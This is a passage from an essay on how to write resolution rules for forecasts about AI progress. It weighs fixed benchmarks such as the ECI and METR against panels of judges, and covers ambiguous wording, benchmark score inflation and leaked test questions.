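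Very short rules have a drawback too, because they can leave a forecast's outcome open to dispute. *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)* (Ren and Khoja, 2025) contains more than 30 forecasts, the first group under a heading that promised "no 'wall'". Many take only a few lines, which makes them easy to read and disagree with. One gave a 90% chance that AI agents would manage software tasks of eight hours or more, at a 50% success rate, by the end of March 2027. It would resolve according to METR's evaluation "and/or other publicly available evaluations". Within two months, METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. But OpenAI later estimated that its agents completed fewer than half of its own research tasks lasting two to four hours. These aren't quite the same as the software tasks in the forecast, but an opponent could count OpenAI's estimate as another public evaluation, and the "and/or" wording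 leaves it unclear which result should decide the forecast.

### Can developers aim at the measure?

Once people rely on a measure, developers have a reason to improve the score without improving the model in other ways. Sarma and colleagues list this pressure, saturation, and the leaking of test questions into training data among the reasons benchmarks degrade. Epoch AI acknowledges that the ECI can overestimate some models for the same reason. This error favours the optimist in a stall forecast, because the index could keep rising after real progress had stopped.

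Score inflation distorts a gain less than a level, because a gain changes only if developers inflate scores more at the end of the period than at the beginning. That may have happened in the November 2024 method claim. The starting record belonged to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose weights Anthropic keeps private, and the final record belonged to the open-weight Kimi K2.

Private tests help because developers can't train on questions they have never seen. Sarma and colleagues recommend such tests. They also think several imperfect signals are worth more than one definitive number, which is another reason to require that a second measure also show a stall.

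### Would a panel of judges do better?

The strongest case for a panel is that exact rules can produce an absurd result. *Systematizing Epistemics* gives the example of a question about whether Democrats would pass a particular numbered bill in the US Senate. The question is clear, but it would resolve "incorrectly" if Congress passed the same text in another bill. A sensible judge would see that what people cared about had happened. Rethink Priorities calls such a question misaligned, meaning that its wording doesn't match its intent, but adds that a proxy can be fine if it carries enough information about what the forecaster cares about.

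The ECI could have the same fault, since even the two models that led it in November failed every work task in the test Hong reported. If the index rose by 14 points in 2027 and models still failed all those tasks, the outcome claim would be false, but a panel might reasonably say that progress had stalled on the work that mattered to them.

Panels have a different weakness because their standards can change. People used to a fast pace may call a year "slow" even if it would have astonished them in 2023. The Metaculus checklist also advises against questions that depend on a person or group saying particular words, unless the words are formal or well-defined terms, and "wall" is neither. A panel therefore needs a concrete task, such as grading the work of the old and new models without knowing which is which.

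The forecaster should also choose the judges before the period begins. The parties to the 2016 bet on cultured meat found their arbiter only after the terms proved unclear. Ren and Khoja did better in a forecast that AI would produce a number theory paper good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics* by the end of 2029, naming the mathematician Daniel Litt as judge and allowing $100,000 of computing per paper. But they didn't name a substitute, which matters for a four-year forecast.

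| | Fixed measure | Panel | Measure, with a panel as fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome claim of November 2024 | False | Probably false, though experts disagreed about the pace in December 2024 | False, and the panel never meets |
| The measure ends or saturates | Void | The panel still decides | The panel decides |
| Scores rise but useful work does not improve | False | Could be true | False |
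| Work for the judges | Minutes | Probably days, for several people | Usually minutes |
| Main weakness | It may measure the wrong thing precisely | Standards can drift | People may argue about when the panel takes over |

A measure with a panel as fallback is usually the best choice, provided that the rules fix the order. Ren and Khoja's forecast that hallucinations would be roughly a fixed problem by the end of 2028 sets no such order. It comes true either if people widely acknowledge that AI systems with internet access almost never invent facts, or if a leading laboratory shows that its model hallucinates about a hundredth as often as GPT-4. The forecast therefore comes true whenever opinion and measurement disagree.

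If neither the ECI nor METR gives a result, a panel would decide the outcome claim instead of the forecast being voided. Its three members, named in advance, would compare the best public models from the start and end of the period on new tasks. They would then vote on whether the gain was less than half the gain between two named earlier models. They could not overrule a valid score. A forecaster who thinks the index will measure the wrong thing can publish a second forecast, with its own probability, about how the panel will vote whether or not there is a valid score.
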